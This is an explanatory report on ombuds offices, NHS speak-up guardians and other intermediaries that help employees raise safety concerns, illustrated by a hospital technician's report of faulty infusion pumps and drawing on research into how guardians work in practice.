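# Ombuds Offices, Speak-Up Guardians and Other Intermediaries for Employee Safety Concerns

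## What an intermediary office does

An intermediary office is an office or a single named person that receives employees' concerns and helps bring them to people who can act on them. Hospitals, nuclear power stations, banks, universities and government departments run such offices under names such as ombuds, guardian, employee concerns programme and whistleblowers' champion. Some offices only listen and advise, while others investigate or press managers until they answer. Most are part of the employer, though a few countries have set up public authorities that do similar work from outside.

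Most concerns never reach such an office. NHS England's *Freedom to Speak Up policy for the NHS* (2022), which every provider of NHS care in England must adopt as a minimum, treats a conversation with a supervisor or line manager as the normal route. An office becomes useful when that conversation fails, either because the manager does not respond or because the manager made the decision that caused the danger. The employee's other options are to go to a more senior manager, take the matter to a regulator or a newspaper, or keep quiet.

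When workers stay silent about a danger, it remains. Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, calculates in its *Impact Report 2025* (2026) that failures to act on warnings in three scandals (the Post Office's Horizon software, the collapse of the contractor Carillion and the case of the nurse Lucy Letby) cost the UK government at least £426 million. But workers who speak up can suffer for it. In the English health service, speak-up guardians support staff in raising concerns. Workers believed that they had suffered for speaking up in 1,285 (4%) of the cases guardians recorded in 2023/24, the National Guardian's Office reported alongside its *Recruitment framework*. The true share may be higher, since a guardian can record a case before anyone has had time to retaliate.

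Employees also doubt that a report will achieve anything. *Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare* (Järvinen, Suhonen and Wiisak, 2026) reviewed 14 empirical studies and found that organisations commonly disregarded concerns or left them unaddressed, and that staff often saw the formal channels as cumbersome, complex and unreliable. Ten of the studies were qualitative and eight came from the United Kingdom, so they illustrate well how such arrangements fail but are a poor guide to how often this happens.

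Legal protection mostly helps after an employer has retaliated. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 lets many British workers seek compensation if their employer punishes them for certain disclosures. The National Guardian's Office, which trained and supported guardians in England until it closed in June 2026, explained in *What everyone who supports speaking up needs to understand* (2025) that the Act does not prevent the punishment or give guidance on handling the concern. An intermediary gets involved earlier, while somebody can still remove the danger and before anyone has retaliated.

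### Inside, outside and in public

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) distinguishes three routes by who receives the information. Internal reporting means telling someone within the organisation, and external reporting means telling a competent authority, usually a regulator. Public disclosure means making the information public, for instance through the press.

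An employee in the EU may go straight to the authority, although member states must encourage internal reporting where the employer can deal with the matter effectively and the employee sees no risk of retaliation. The Directive sets stricter conditions for going public. It protects an employee who has already reported externally if no appropriate action followed in time. It also protects an employee who reasonably believes that the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, or that an external report would bring retaliation or have little chance of success.

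The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has a weaker form of the same preference. It normally expects workers to tell their employer about a concern before they contact the NRC, or at the same time. Its staff ask workers who call whether they have tried their supervisor and the site's employee concerns programme, and if not, why not. Workers don't need to have answers to these questions to raise a safety concern.

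### The path of one concern

Suppose a technician in a hospital's equipment department is testing infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. After a recent software update, three of the twenty pumps on her bench run faster than their displays show. Her manager approved the update without the usual bench tests. When she tells him about the three pumps, he says the manufacturer has certified the software and asks her to get on with the backlog.

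She first needs advice. She may not know whether this is a matter for the patient safety team, the manufacturer or a regulator, and she may want to talk it through before committing to anything. An organisational ombuds, a neutral and informal adviser who makes no decisions, suits this stage well. At the University of California, Santa Cruz, for example, ombuds keep no permanent records and share nothing without permission, according to UCSC Ombuds' *Standards of Practice*. The one exception is an imminent threat of serious harm, which could well include a pump that overdoses patients, so she would be wise to ask about the exception before she describes the pumps. An English guardian can also explain her options, but the National Guardian's Office did not expect guardians to give legal advice, and pointed workers with legal questions to trade unions and services such as Protect.

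An employee who decides to report a concern has to decide who may know her name. NHS England offers staff three ways to report. In an open report, the recipient can share her identity with anyone involved in the response. In a confidential report, the recipient knows who she is but does not tell others without her consent. In an anonymous report, even the recipient does not know who she is.

Anonymity makes a report harder to use, even though it sounds safest. If an employee slips an unsigned note about pumps under a door, nobody can ask her which ones she tested or at what settings. CIRAS, an independent reporting service for British rail workers, declines anonymous reports for this reason. Its *Confidential vs anonymous reporting* explains that CIRAS analysts know who the reporter is, ask further questions and relay the company's reply. They remove identifying details before they pass the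 concern to the company. An employer can still build a channel through which an anonymous reporter gets answers, as the NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) recommends.

Even when an office promises confidentiality, the content of a report can reveal who made it, as Transparency International notes in *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?*. If only two people in the hospital test pumps, the manager can easily guess who reported the problem. The office can lower this risk by being careful about how it passes on the information, for instance by asking the safety team to check every device that received the update instead of only the three pumps on the employee's bench.

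The office then sorts each concern by urgency and type. The NRC advises employers to make safety a primary factor in deciding which concerns to take up first and how deeply to evaluate each one. For example, a report of a possible overdose should be handled before a complaint about rotas.

Classifying a concern by kind is harder, and the categories overlap. An ordinary concern is anything an employee thinks is going wrong that the organisation can put right in its normal running. It does not have to meet a legal threshold. NHS England's policy, for example, covers anything that gets in the way of patient care or affects a person's working life. A technical disagreement arises when competent people judge the same facts differently. If the manager had run the tests, seen the same deviation and concluded that it was too small to hurt anyone, he and the technician would have had a technical disagreement.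 A search for misconduct would find nothing, because nobody would have done wrong. The technician would need a qualified third person to judge the question.

Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger in the public interest. Järvinen and colleagues place it on a continuum of raising concerns, at the point where a professional no longer believes that ordinary channels can deal with the matter safely or effectively. On their view, the technician becomes a whistleblower when she stops trusting her manager to deal with her concern. Legislators instead define whistleblowing by what is reported. The EU Directive covers "breaches", meaning acts or omissions in listed areas of EU law that are unlawful or defeat the purpose of the rules. The same report can therefore count as whistleblowing under the first definition but not under the legal one.

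A concern also differs from a personal grievance. The Independent National Whistleblowing Officer (INWO) handles whistleblowing complaints about the NHS in Scotland. To tell the two apart, INWO's *FAQs* suggests asking whether the issue concerns only the individual's own employment or has a wider impact. INWO also holds that the confidential contacts who first hear a concern should not decide whether it counts as whistleblowing. This is a sensible precaution, because labelling a concern too early can end the case. The National Guardian's Office reported hearing people in the English health service say they could not protect a worker because the issue was not a "qualifying disclosure" under the 1998 Act. The Office called this a misunderstanding, because the Act provides redress when protection fails and nothing in it stops an employer from protecting anyone.

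Somebody must then escalate the concern past the manager to a person who can withdraw the pumps. An office can add most at this step, because a director can easily overlook one technician's email, but a guardian who already meets the director regularly can ask again the next week. If the first response fails, NHS England's policy allows staff to escalate to the senior lead for speaking up or, in an NHS trust, to a non-executive director, a board member who does not run the organisation day to day. Staff can also go outside the organisation to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and care services in England, or to NHS England.

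An inquiry establishes the facts. NHS England wants the investigator to be suitably independent and trained, and to come from another organisation if necessary. Guardians do not investigate, as the CQC (2024) tells its own staff, but employee concerns programmes at nuclear sites commonly do. Practitioners disagree about whether one office should combine support, neutrality and investigation. For a serious safety issue, the NRC recommends looking for the problem's root cause and extent. In the pump case, the investigator would therefore ask whether three pumps run fast, why the update did not go through its tests, and which other devices received it.

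The technician should then hear what came of her report. EU law gives an employer seven days to acknowledge a report. Within three months of that acknowledgement, the employer must tell the reporter what action it has taken or plans to take, and why. Feedback is partly a courtesy, but it also helps check the inquiry. If the investigator tested the wrong model of pump, the technician is the most likely to notice. She can appeal or take her concern outside the organization only if she knows the result.

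The last task is to protect her from detriment, which is any harm at work that a person suffers for raising a concern. This task begins as soon as she speaks and may continue after everything else has ended. Detriment covers far more than dismissal, and the EU list includes withheld training, a poor reference, ostracism, non-renewal of a contract and referral to a psychiatrist.

Suppose that four months later the manager proposes to let her fixed-term contract lapse. The NRC suggests that senior managers review such decisions before they take effect and work through four points:

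- whether the employee raised a concern or did something else that the law protects
- whether the proposed action would harm her position
- whether the employer knew about the concern
- whether any evidence connects the action to the concern

Reviewers can also put the decision on hold while they examine it. An intermediary office can prompt this review but can rarely block the decision itself. If the case reaches a court in the EU, the employee has to show only that she made a report and suffered a detriment. The employer must then prove that it had good grounds. Under the American test, confidentiality can weaken her case, because the better the office has hidden her name, the harder it is to show that the employer knew she had made the report.

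### The main forms

Few offices cover the whole of this path. The table gives the usual location and main power of each form, and individual offices vary.

| Form | Location | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational ombuds | Inside the organisation, outside line management, reporting to the top | Advises and helps resolve problems informally; decides nothing |
| Speak-up guardian | Usually inside the organisation, with access to senior leaders | Presses managers to respond and to give feedback |
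| Employee concerns programme | Inside the employer, outside line management | Takes in and investigates concerns |
| Dissent procedure | Inside the organisation whose position an employee disputes | Obliges a senior official to answer a written objection with reasons |
| Senior champion | On the board or in senior management | Oversees the whistleblowing arrangements as a whole |
| Rights coordinator | In a US inspector general's office | Informs employees of their rights; does not represent them |
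| Public authority | Outside the employer, in government | Depending on the country, advises employees or investigates wrongdoing and retaliation |

The ombuds has the least formal power and the most developed professional code. The International Ombuds Association's *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (2022) lists independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality as the principles of ombuds work. The Association also wants an ombuds programme to report to the highest authority possible.

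A dissent procedure is designed for technical disagreement. The NRC runs two for its own staff. A nonconcurrence is an objection to a draft document still under review, and a differing professional opinion is an objection to an established agency position. Under the NRC's (2023) directive on differing professional opinions, a panel of employees who know the subject reviews the objection. A senior official, normally the head of an office or region, then makes a decision and explains it to the objector. The agency aims to finish within 135 business days and to decide any appeal within another 77.

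Under *SYSC 18 Whistleblowing*, the UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) rules for banks and insurers, the champion is responsible for the integrity, independence and effectiveness of the firm's whistleblowing procedures but does not have to handle disclosures personally. The FCA expects firms to appoint a non-executive director as champion if they have one.

Public authorities vary most in the services they offer. Loyens and Vandekerckhove (2018) compared the Netherlands with ten other countries in *The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority in an international perspective*. Only the Netherlands had a single government-funded agency that combined advice, psychosocial care, investigation and prevention for both the public and private sectors. In the other countries, an employee might have to go to a different place for each service.

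People now ask whether frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, should have offices of this kind, because existing reporting routes suit their employees poorly. Much of what worries these employees may be lawful. Releasing a model after limited testing, for example, may neither break a rule nor defeat the purpose of one, in which case it is not a breach under the EU Directive. A concern may also depend on a specialist judgement, such as whether a given test would have revealed a dangerous ability, which a journalist or a generalist regulator would struggle to assess. The evidence often exists only inside the company. A regulator could take away one of the technician's pumps and measure its flow, but nobody outside an AI company can examine an unreleased model unless the company or the law gives them access.

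## Neutral, advocate or investigator

The person who receives the technician's report about the fast pumps can take one of four roles. A neutral ombuds takes no side and helps her decide what to do. An adviser or advocate works for her. An advocate for the concern wants somebody to deal with the pumps, however the technician's quarrel with the manager ends. A fact-finder wants to establish whether the pumps run fast and why. Job titles don't reliably show which role someone has. The oil company BP had an ombudsman whose office carried out investigations, although the main professional body for ombuds inside organisations tells them not to conduct formal investigations.

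### One concern in four offices

The neutral ombuds asks the technician what she wants to happen and goes through her options with her. If she agrees, the ombuds may also phone the manager or arrange a meeting between them. The ombuds will not rule on whether the pumps are dangerous and cannot order anyone to withdraw them. The technician leaves with a clearer plan, but telling an ombuds may not count as putting the hospital on notice.

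If she fears for her job, she needs someone who works for her. A union official or lawyer would tell her to put the readings in a dated email, and would argue her case if the hospital let her contract lapse. The Government Accountability Project (GAP), an American non-profit law firm, does this for whistleblowers and represents a few of them in court. But an adviser serves the client's interests, which can differ from the patients'. If the hospital offered her a good post in another department, a loyal adviser might tell her to take it and stop arguing, even though the pumps would stay on the wards.

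An advocate for the concern would keep asking about the pumps after she had moved. She would probably get an answer sooner than she could alone. But the advocate would not defend her at a disciplinary hearing, and might want to continue when she would rather drop the matter.

A fact-finder would measure the flow of all twenty pumps, look up who approved the update and interview the manager. The technician would get a finding, but it might go against her, for instance if her own flow meter needed calibrating.

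A finding in her favour might not settle the matter either. In 2009 Kenneth Abbott, a contractor on BP's Atlantis platform in the Gulf of Mexico, told the company's ombudsman that the platform lacked required "as-built" drawings of its systems. The ombudsman, retired federal judge Stanley Sporkin, later substantiated the complaint, according to an article on the Reef Relief Founders website. Billie Garde, the deputy ombudsman, offered Abbott a detailed briefing on the results and told him that the office did not act as BP's lawyers. BOEMRE, then the US regulator of offshore drilling, interviewed 29 people, analysed more than 3,400 drawings and related documents, and found most of Abbott's allegations unfounded. It did find problems in how BP organised, stored and labelled its drawings, but no evidence that these had made the platform unsafe in any specific way. Whether the paperwork is in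 order is a separate question from whether the platform is safe, so a fact-finder should agree with the reporter at the start which one the inquiry will answer.

### What the professional standards allow

The International Ombuds Association's *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (2026) sets the Association's existing standards beside proposed new wording. Both versions keep the four principles of ombuds work, and each principle limits the role:

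- **Independence** gives the ombuds sole discretion over whether and how to take up a concern.
- **Impartiality** means having no personal interest in the outcome. The ombuds promotes fair processes but does not advocate for anyone.
- **Informality** rules out making policy decisions, judging disputes, taking part in disciplinary processes and conducting formal investigations.
- **Confidentiality** covers the visitor's identity and what the visitor says, with a few exceptions.

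The technician can ask an ombuds to raise her concern about the pumps with a director, but the ombuds has discretion over whether to do so, and she has no right to insist.

The Association used to call its second principle "neutrality". In its *IOA Standards of Practice Ethical Principles FAQs* (2020), it explained that many practitioners thought the word suggested passivity, when an ombuds should actively promote a fair process.

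Practitioners often divide the profession into classical, organisational and advocate ombuds. The classical ombuds is a public official who investigates complaints about government. The American Bar Association's *Standards for the Establishment and Operation of Ombuds Offices* (2004) uses four categories, of which the "legislative" ombuds is closest to the classical kind.

| Type | Usual complaints | Powers |
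|---|---|---|
| Legislative | From the public or insiders, about government bodies | Investigates, can subpoena evidence, reports publicly |
| Executive | From the public or insiders, about an agency or company | Investigates and reports |
| Organisational | From employees, members or contractors, about their organisation | Makes informal inquiries, can argue for change inside the organisation |
| Advocate | From or about a designated group, such as care home residents | Represents the group, can start legal action if the facts warrant it |

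None of these ombuds should make binding decisions or compel anyone to follow a recommendation. Even the advocate ombuds has to evaluate a complaint objectively before taking it up, which a lawyer acting for the technician would not have to do. Under the 2004 standards, then, the ombuds first inquires impartially and may then argue for any change the inquiry shows is necessary.

The Bar Association has since narrowed the role of the organisational ombuds. Its *Organizational Ombuds Practices Act* (2026), a model law that it urges US states to adopt, provides that the ombuds "does not advocate on behalf of anyone" and conducts no formal investigations for the organisation. The ombuds may still raise issues and give feedback on systemic problems, but the Act does not repeat the earlier express authority to advocate for change.

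Before the Bar Association adopted the first version of its broad standards in 2001, representatives of the United States Ombudsman Association (USOA) warned that the standards would weaken existing offices set up by statute. People may expect too much or too little of an office if the same name covers those with subpoena powers and those that only listen.

### Neutrality and its critics

Neutrality has practical advantages. A manager who thinks an office works for his accuser may call a lawyer before answering its questions. He might tell a neutral office that he skipped bench tests because two of his staff were off sick. Employees also need to trust that the office is neutral. As one university ombuds told Pappas (*The Paradox of Informal Justice*, 2021), nobody would use an office with a reputation as an agent of the institution.

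A neutral office can also step in before anyone has made an accusation that someone else has to deny. This is valuable if most disputes start without bad intent. Brock was the founding chair of a council that mediated whistleblower disputes at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site in Washington State. In *Filling in the Holes in Whistleblower Protection Systems* (2013), he writes that, in his experience, most cases there grew out of misunderstandings, poor practices or ignorance about how to handle a concern, rather than bad intent. The employee had usually noticed something relevant, though the problem was not always what either side had thought. An office that has not prejudged the case can follow the evidence to a different problem without embarrassment.

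Critics reply that the two sides are unequal. The hospital has lawyers, a personnel department and control over the technician's contract, while she has three bench readings. If an ombuds treats both alike and the talks fail, the update stays on the pumps, which is what the manager wanted. Burgess and Burgess, whom Pappas quotes, wrote in 1996 that neutral intervention between unequal parties "often simply sugar-coats the domination of one group by another". They also recognized that the more a neutral helps the weaker side, the less neutral that person can be.

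Pappas's own study suggests that ombuds often resolve this tension case by case. Between 2011 and 2014 he interviewed 14 ombuds at large American universities, mainly about how they handled sexual misconduct. All of them worked in offices that professed to follow the International Ombuds Association's standards. Some kept closely to the standards, while others described themselves as impartial and then told him how they had argued for a visitor or acted to protect the university. The goal they mentioned most often was keeping the administration's support for their office. The sample is small and the subject is far from engineering, so the study cannot show how common such lapses are, but it does show that an office's written standards are weak evidence of how its ombuds behaves.

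Strict neutrality also had a drawback. One ombuds expected another victim of the same faculty member to come to the office within a year or two. The ombuds wanted victims to confront such people but never told victims this, because stating a preference would have breached neutrality.

The main weakness of neutrality in safety cases is that the people in danger are often not among those the ombuds is trying to treat fairly. The technician and her manager might both be content to retest the pumps next quarter, but the patients would have had no say. Pappas cites a survey of students who had used an ombuds. About half of the cases ended unfavourably, yet most of the students who did not get a favourable outcome still thought the process was fair. That is a good result for a personal dispute, but in a safety case the reporter may be satisfied while the danger remains.

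An office that advocates for employees loses some of its access to employers. Loyens and Vandekerckhove found that employers do not always regard GAP as independent and fair, even though it seeks settlements that suit both sides. A hospital might deal with such an advocate only through its lawyers.

### Why the roles conflict

Suppose the technician had argued with her manager about holiday dates the week before she tested the pumps. Her adviser needs to know this and must keep it private, while an investigator would have to weigh it. If the same person did both jobs, the technician would be wise not to mention the argument, and she would get worse advice as a result. The manager could also fairly object to a finding by someone who had helped draft the complaint. The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority handles advice and investigation in separate departments.

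Offices do not always make clear whether they are neutral or have an investigative role. The US Department of Energy's *Hanford ECP Brochure* (2025) describes the site's employee concerns programme as a "neutral third party", but the programme can also have concerns investigated. An employee with something awkward to admit cannot tell from this how much it is safe to say.

It is also hard to be neutral while demanding an outcome. If an ombuds tells a director to withdraw the pumps, the manager will reasonably conclude that the ombuds has taken the technician's side, and he may conclude this on much less evidence. One ombuds whom Pappas interviewed used to attend disciplinary hearings as a neutral observer at the employee's request, but stopped after a hearing officer interrupted the ombuds's opening statement with "shut up and sit down, we know who you're here for!"

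### Impartial about the facts, insistent on an answer

An office can compromise by taking no view on who is right but insisting that somebody answer the concern. English speak-up guardians work roughly this way. *Being a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian*, from the National Guardian's Office, lists impartiality among their values, although their job is to press for a response. The two are compatible in principle, since a guardian can ask the hospital to measure the flow of the pumps by Friday without believing that they run fast.

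The difficulty comes when the hospital gives a poor answer. Suppose the manager replies that the manufacturer has certified the software, without having the pumps measured. To send the reply back, the guardian has to judge that it does not address the concern. That is easy here, because the technician reported a measurement and the manager replied with a certificate. It would be much harder if the manager had sent twelve pages of statistics arguing that the deviation was harmless. A guardian without technical training could check that the reply was complete but would need an independent expert to check that it was correct.

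The council at Hanford brought partisans and neutrals together instead of relying on one person to be impartial. As Brock describes it, three company members, three members from employee advocacy organisations and three neutrals usually considered a case under a neutral chair. None of them had been involved in the dispute. A subcommittee with at least one member from each group interviewed witnesses and reviewed documents, and the full council then tried to agree on what had happened and what would put it right. In the meantime, the council could arrange a temporary transfer or take other steps to stop the conflict getting worse. With minor exceptions, the company had to accept any recommendation on which the whole council agreed, but the employee could refuse it.

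This design gives the reporter a rare combination of an advocate in the room, a joint account of the facts and a remedy that binds the employer. The record looks impressive. Brock reports that the council received about 140 cases over sixteen years, accepted about half and resolved all of those it accepted. The University of Washington reported that an earlier council at the site spent an average of $62,000 on each of its 40 cases, compared with at least several hundred thousand dollars for most federal whistleblower cases. According to Government Executive's *Healing Hanford* (1999), a council case involved about 25 people for a few days each, while the traditional route sometimes took more than 100 people and thousands of hours.

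These figures need some caution because much of the evidence comes from the council itself or its founding chair. The council also chose which cases to take, so its success rate is weak evidence about the cases it turned away. Its power over the companies depended on their consent. In March 2003 one of them, Fluor Hanford, withdrew to invest in its own safety efforts, and the earlier council closed.

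### Matching the role to the concern

A neutral ombuds suits interpersonal conflict best. If the technician and her manager have simply stopped speaking, they mostly need a way to work together again, and who started it matters little. An imperfect settlement is unlikely to injure anyone else.

A technical dispute needs a fact-finder who knows the subject, and someone to make sure that the finding gets a response. If one person says that a pump delivers 10% too much and another says that it is accurate, a compromise of 5% would make no sense, but an ombuds can still help them agree on a test to settle the question. NASA has had ombuds since 2005, and their remit includes safety and mission issues. NASA's *What is the Ombuds Office?* describes them as listening to employees and weighing options with them, so the engineering judgement has to come from someone else.

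When concealment is suspected, the case needs an investigator who can secure documents, and the reporter needs a separate adviser. An informal approach can do harm in these cases. If the technician thinks her manager deleted the test logs, a friendly phone call from an ombuds would alert him and give him a chance to delete the backups too. The investigator should come from outside the hospital if its senior managers may be involved.

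A concern can also change type. The technician may begin by complaining about her manager's temper, then dispute his reading of the data, and then discover that the logs are missing. An ombuds who has been helping her should then promptly tell her that she needs someone else. The American Bar Association wants ombuds to warn visitors that the timing of formal action can affect their legal rights, and that an ombuds is no substitute for a lawyer. If she spends months in informal talks, she may lose the chance to bring a claim.

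## How guardians take up concerns in English hospitals

Since October 2016, every NHS trust, the type of public body that runs England's hospitals, ambulance services and mental health services, has had to appoint a speak-up guardian. The role grew out of one of the worst disasters in the history of the English health service, the failure of care at Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust in the 2000s. People saw plenty of signs of trouble there but did not act. The lawyer Sir Robert Francis led the public inquiry. The government then asked him to review how the whole service treated staff who raised concerns because, as the UK government's *Freedom to Speak up consultation* explains, some wards and weaker institutions elsewhere had also failed to face up to problems.

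Francis reported in 2015 that staff across the service were reluctant to speak up because they doubted that anyone would listen and feared retaliation. In a survey for his review, 30% of those who had raised a concern felt unsafe afterwards. He proposed that each trust appoint an independent, impartial guardian who could speak to anyone inside or outside the trust, had dedicated time for the job, and was tenacious enough to get safety issues dealt with. Martin, Chew and Dixon-Woods point out in *Uncovering, creating or constructing problems* (2020) that neither Francis nor the government specified in any detail how trusts should appoint guardians or to whom guardians should answer. Trusts had to pay for the role themselves. Henrietta Hughes, then the National Guardian, welcomed open competition or elections and disapproved of a "tap on the shoulder", according to MiP's *Henrietta Hughes,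 NHS National Guardian*, but her office did not specify whether guardians should work full time or where in the organisation they should sit.

### From first contact to feedback

The technician with the fast pumps could go to her hospital's guardian whether she was a permanent employee, an agency worker, a student or a volunteer, and even after she had left. Since July 2026, trusts have had to publish their guardians' names and contact details so that people without a work computer can find them.

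Some guardians also have helpers in other departments. The Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust, which has more than 17,000 staff, has 16 "champions" from clinical, administrative and facilities teams who help colleagues reach the guardian. The trust's guardians write in the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026) that doctors now speak up more often, and that the champion for estates and facilities brought out previously unnoticed concerns among porters. This is the service's own account of its success, but it makes sense that a porter would rather start with someone who knows the work.

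The guardian has to record every case. An assistant may help with the data but should not manage the mailbox where cases arrive, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Recording and Reporting Webinar Questions answered* (2024). Otherwise the assistant could learn a worker's name before the worker has agreed to share it with anyone besides the guardian.

The guardian then thanks her, checks that they have understood the problem, goes through her options and asks what she is willing to share. She might let the guardian pass on the three flow readings but not her name. The guardian cannot promise complete secrecy, because the law sometimes requires disclosure. One guardian told Martin and colleagues that anonymity would not hold for something serious or for a criminal investigation. The National Guardian's Office's *Guardian Development Guide 2023* (2023) warns that people are also harder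 to protect in small organisations. The guardian's discretion also achieves little if a director asks who complained, so NHS England's guide for leaders, *Freedom to Speak Up* (2022), tells them not to seek out people who have spoken up.

The Guardian Service, a company that supplies guardians to NHS organisations, found in *Turning data into intelligence* that in more than half of contacts, the guardian did not escalate the concern. The technician, for example, might only want to work out what to say to her manager's manager.

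If the technician wants the guardian to act, the guardian takes the concern to someone who can deal with it, such as a senior manager, the personnel department or the patient safety team. The response could range from a conversation to a full investigation. Guardians usually try to resolve a concern locally first. Under NHS England's *Internal Freedom to Speak Up (FTSU) Policy* (2020), which covered its own staff, the guardian closed the case if this worked. The technician has already tried her manager, so her guardian would probably go to the patient safety team and ask how it will test the pumps and by when.

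The guardian then keeps asking what has been done about the concern. A director of nursing told Martin and colleagues that the guardian at her trust followed each concern through "to make us account for responding to them properly", and let her know when a response was missing or not good enough.

If the patient safety team doesn't reply, the guardian can go to the executive who leads on speaking up, or to the non-executive director with the same role. The non-executive director checks that investigations are rigorous and helps to escalate them. Above them are the chief executive and the chair of the board, who should both meet the guardian regularly under guidance from NHS England (2021). In the National Guardian's Office's 2021 survey, reported in the trade magazine HSJ, 81.9% of guardians said they had direct access to the non-executive director, down from 87.7% a year earlier.

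A guardian who cannot get the board to act can turn to NHS England or the CQC, though neither will get involved in an individual employment matter. They might look into the pumps, but the technician would have to take any dispute about her contract to the hospital or an employment tribunal.

Once there is an outcome, the guardian makes sure the technician hears about it. NHS England wants organisations to share the full investigation report with the person who spoke up wherever possible. Sometimes an organisation cannot share even the outcome, for instance because it concerns another employee's disciplinary record. The guardian also asks the technician how she found the process.

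The guardian should also find out whether the technician has suffered for speaking up. Under NHS England's guide to recording cases, *Freedom to Speak Up data collection*, the guardian records detriment if she believes she has suffered it, even if she doesn't use that word. If she says she has had only night shifts since she reported the pumps, this counts. The guardian opens a separate case for it, even if the first one is still open. This is sensible because the hospital could fix the pumps and close the original case while she was still on nights. The same rule covers someone who first spoke up to a manager and comes to the guardian only after suffering for it.

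### The limits of the role

A guardian cannot withdraw the pumps, order anyone else to do so, or decide whether the technician or her manager is right.

Guardians also cannot give anyone legal protection. If the technician claimed compensation under the Public Interest Disclosure Act, the employment tribunal would apply the Act's criteria for who made the disclosure, what it was about and who received it. The guardian's opinion that she was a whistleblower would not settle any of these points.

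The ban on investigating can be hard to keep to. One guardian told Martin and colleagues about a worker who worked on different wards and thought something was badly wrong on one of them. The guardian said, "I'm not supposed to investigate", but went to see the matron in charge anyway. The matron was defensive at first, but they talked for about an hour and a half, and she ended up saying that nobody else had listened to her and her staff's concerns about the ward. If the guardian had only forwarded the report, they might never have learned that the matron was worried too.

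### What people bring to guardians

In March 2026, 1,519 guardians served 820 organisations, according to the National Guardian's Office. Of these guardians, 417 worked in NHS trusts and the rest in places such as private providers, general practices and hospices. Guardians received 38,158 cases in 2024/25, more than five times as many as in 2017/18. There were also more guardians by then, and more people had heard of them, so the increase does not mean that care became five times more dangerous. Growth has recently stopped, with 18,113 cases between April and September 2025, almost exactly as many as in the same months of 2024.

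Most of these cases were about how people treat each other at work. A case can have several themes, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Theme, April to September 2025 | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate attitudes and behaviours | 7,535 | 41.6% |
| Worker safety or wellbeing | 7,097 | 39.2% |
| Bullying and harassment | 3,202 | 17.7% |
| Patient safety or quality of care | 3,083 | 17.0% |

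The share of cases involving patient safety has fallen, but the number appears to have risen. Martin and colleagues cite an early national analysis in which 32% of cases involved patient safety or quality. If that share had applied to every case in 2017/18, guardians would have heard fewer than 2,300 safety concerns that year. They now hear more than 3,000 in six months.

The categories also depend on how people describe their problem. If the technician says that her manager shouts at her whenever she questions a test result, the guardian could easily record this only as inappropriate behaviour. By asking a few more questions, the guardian would learn about her concern with the pumps. The guardian should then record a patient safety concern as well, even if no one has confirmed a risk yet.

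The main conclusion of a study by Martin and colleagues in the journal *Health* is that guardians may be most useful in helping people work out what their concern is. Between July 2017 and January 2018, the researchers interviewed 51 people by telephone, including ten guardians, managers at trusts and officials at national bodies. Managers tended to want a narrow role in which guardians directed people to the right office and dealt with serious whistleblowing. Some feared that guardians would take over the work of line managers or look for problems where there were none, and one wondered whether a full-time guardian would be "touting for business".

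The guardians said that few of the concerns they heard amounted to whistleblowing and that many did not fit any existing procedure. One pointed out that people whose problem did fit a procedure would already have gone to their union, their manager or the personnel department. Apparent quarrels between colleagues sometimes turned out to affect patients. One guardian had heard from staff whose managers would not let them do their whole job, which limited what they could do for patients.

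This evidence suggests that an office that only sorts reports into categories will miss some of the most valuable ones. But the evidence is limited, because the interviews took place when the role was new and the guardians were describing their own usefulness. Nobody has shown how often a vague worry leads a guardian to a real danger.

### One title, many jobs

*Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians'* (Jones, Maben and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of the role and was funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR). The researchers reviewed the international literature on helping health workers to speak up and interviewed 87 guardians by telephone. They then spent three months in four acute hospital trusts and two mental health trusts, where they observed and interviewed 106 guardians and people who worked with them.

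Researchers found so much variation that they called "Freedom to Speak Up Guardian" an umbrella term for several different roles. Some guardians worked full time and had a budget, while others did the job alongside another one, with little time and no resources. Seniority also varied, and both senior and junior guardians faced drawbacks. A senior guardian quoted by NIHR Evidence, which summarises research for the public, said that some staff found the guardian too senior to approach, while more junior guardians struggled to get a response from managers.

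Lack of time was the most damaging problem. Guardians who were short of time struggled to respond to concerns and had little chance to compare cases, so they could miss a pattern such as three complaints about the same ward. Many guardians found the work stressful and had little psychological support.

A lack of time may also have distorted the national figures. Jones and colleagues found that guardians adapted the guidance on which concerns to count. The consultancy James and West describes guardians who dismissed concerns they considered minor to save time. Two hospitals with the same number of recorded cases may therefore have had quite different numbers of worried staff.

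The study lists conditions for introducing the role successfully, each building on the one before. A trust's leaders should agree early on the role's importance and purpose. They should then adopt policies that fit this view, check often how the arrangement is working, and provide enough time and money. If leaders do all this, the researchers expect a climate in which staff speak up and the guardian can stay well. At a minimum, the researchers want guardians to have full-time employment, a budget, a workspace, a standard system for reporting concerns and dedicated mental health support. Full-time employment is reasonable for the large trusts they studied but would make little sense in a small hospice.

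The evidence for these conditions comes mostly from interviews and observation, so it is better at showing what hinders guardians than what makes hospitals safer. The researchers also warn that the people who agreed to be interviewed may have been unusually favourable to guardians. Because the role varies so much, they think comparing guardians' effectiveness would mean little without accounting for those differences.

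Some hospital leaders also doubted that new procedures and guardians would reassure staff who had seen colleagues suffer for speaking up, according to *Senior stakeholder views on policies to foster a culture of openness* (Martin, Chew and Dixon-Woods, 2018), an earlier article based on the same 51 interviews. One leader said that a team could remember a disciplinary case for many years.

### Challenging one's own employer

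Most guardians work for the organisation they challenge. The leaders they question also decide how many hours guardians get for the role and whether they have a private room to meet people in. A guardian with another job in the hospital may also depend on a manager who is involved in one of the cases. A director who is short of nurses may believe in good faith that a nurse who is also a guardian should spend four days a week on the ward. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the National Guardian's Office took 184 support calls from guardians, and 37.2% were requests for help with the role itself, often because leaders gave them too little support or protected time.

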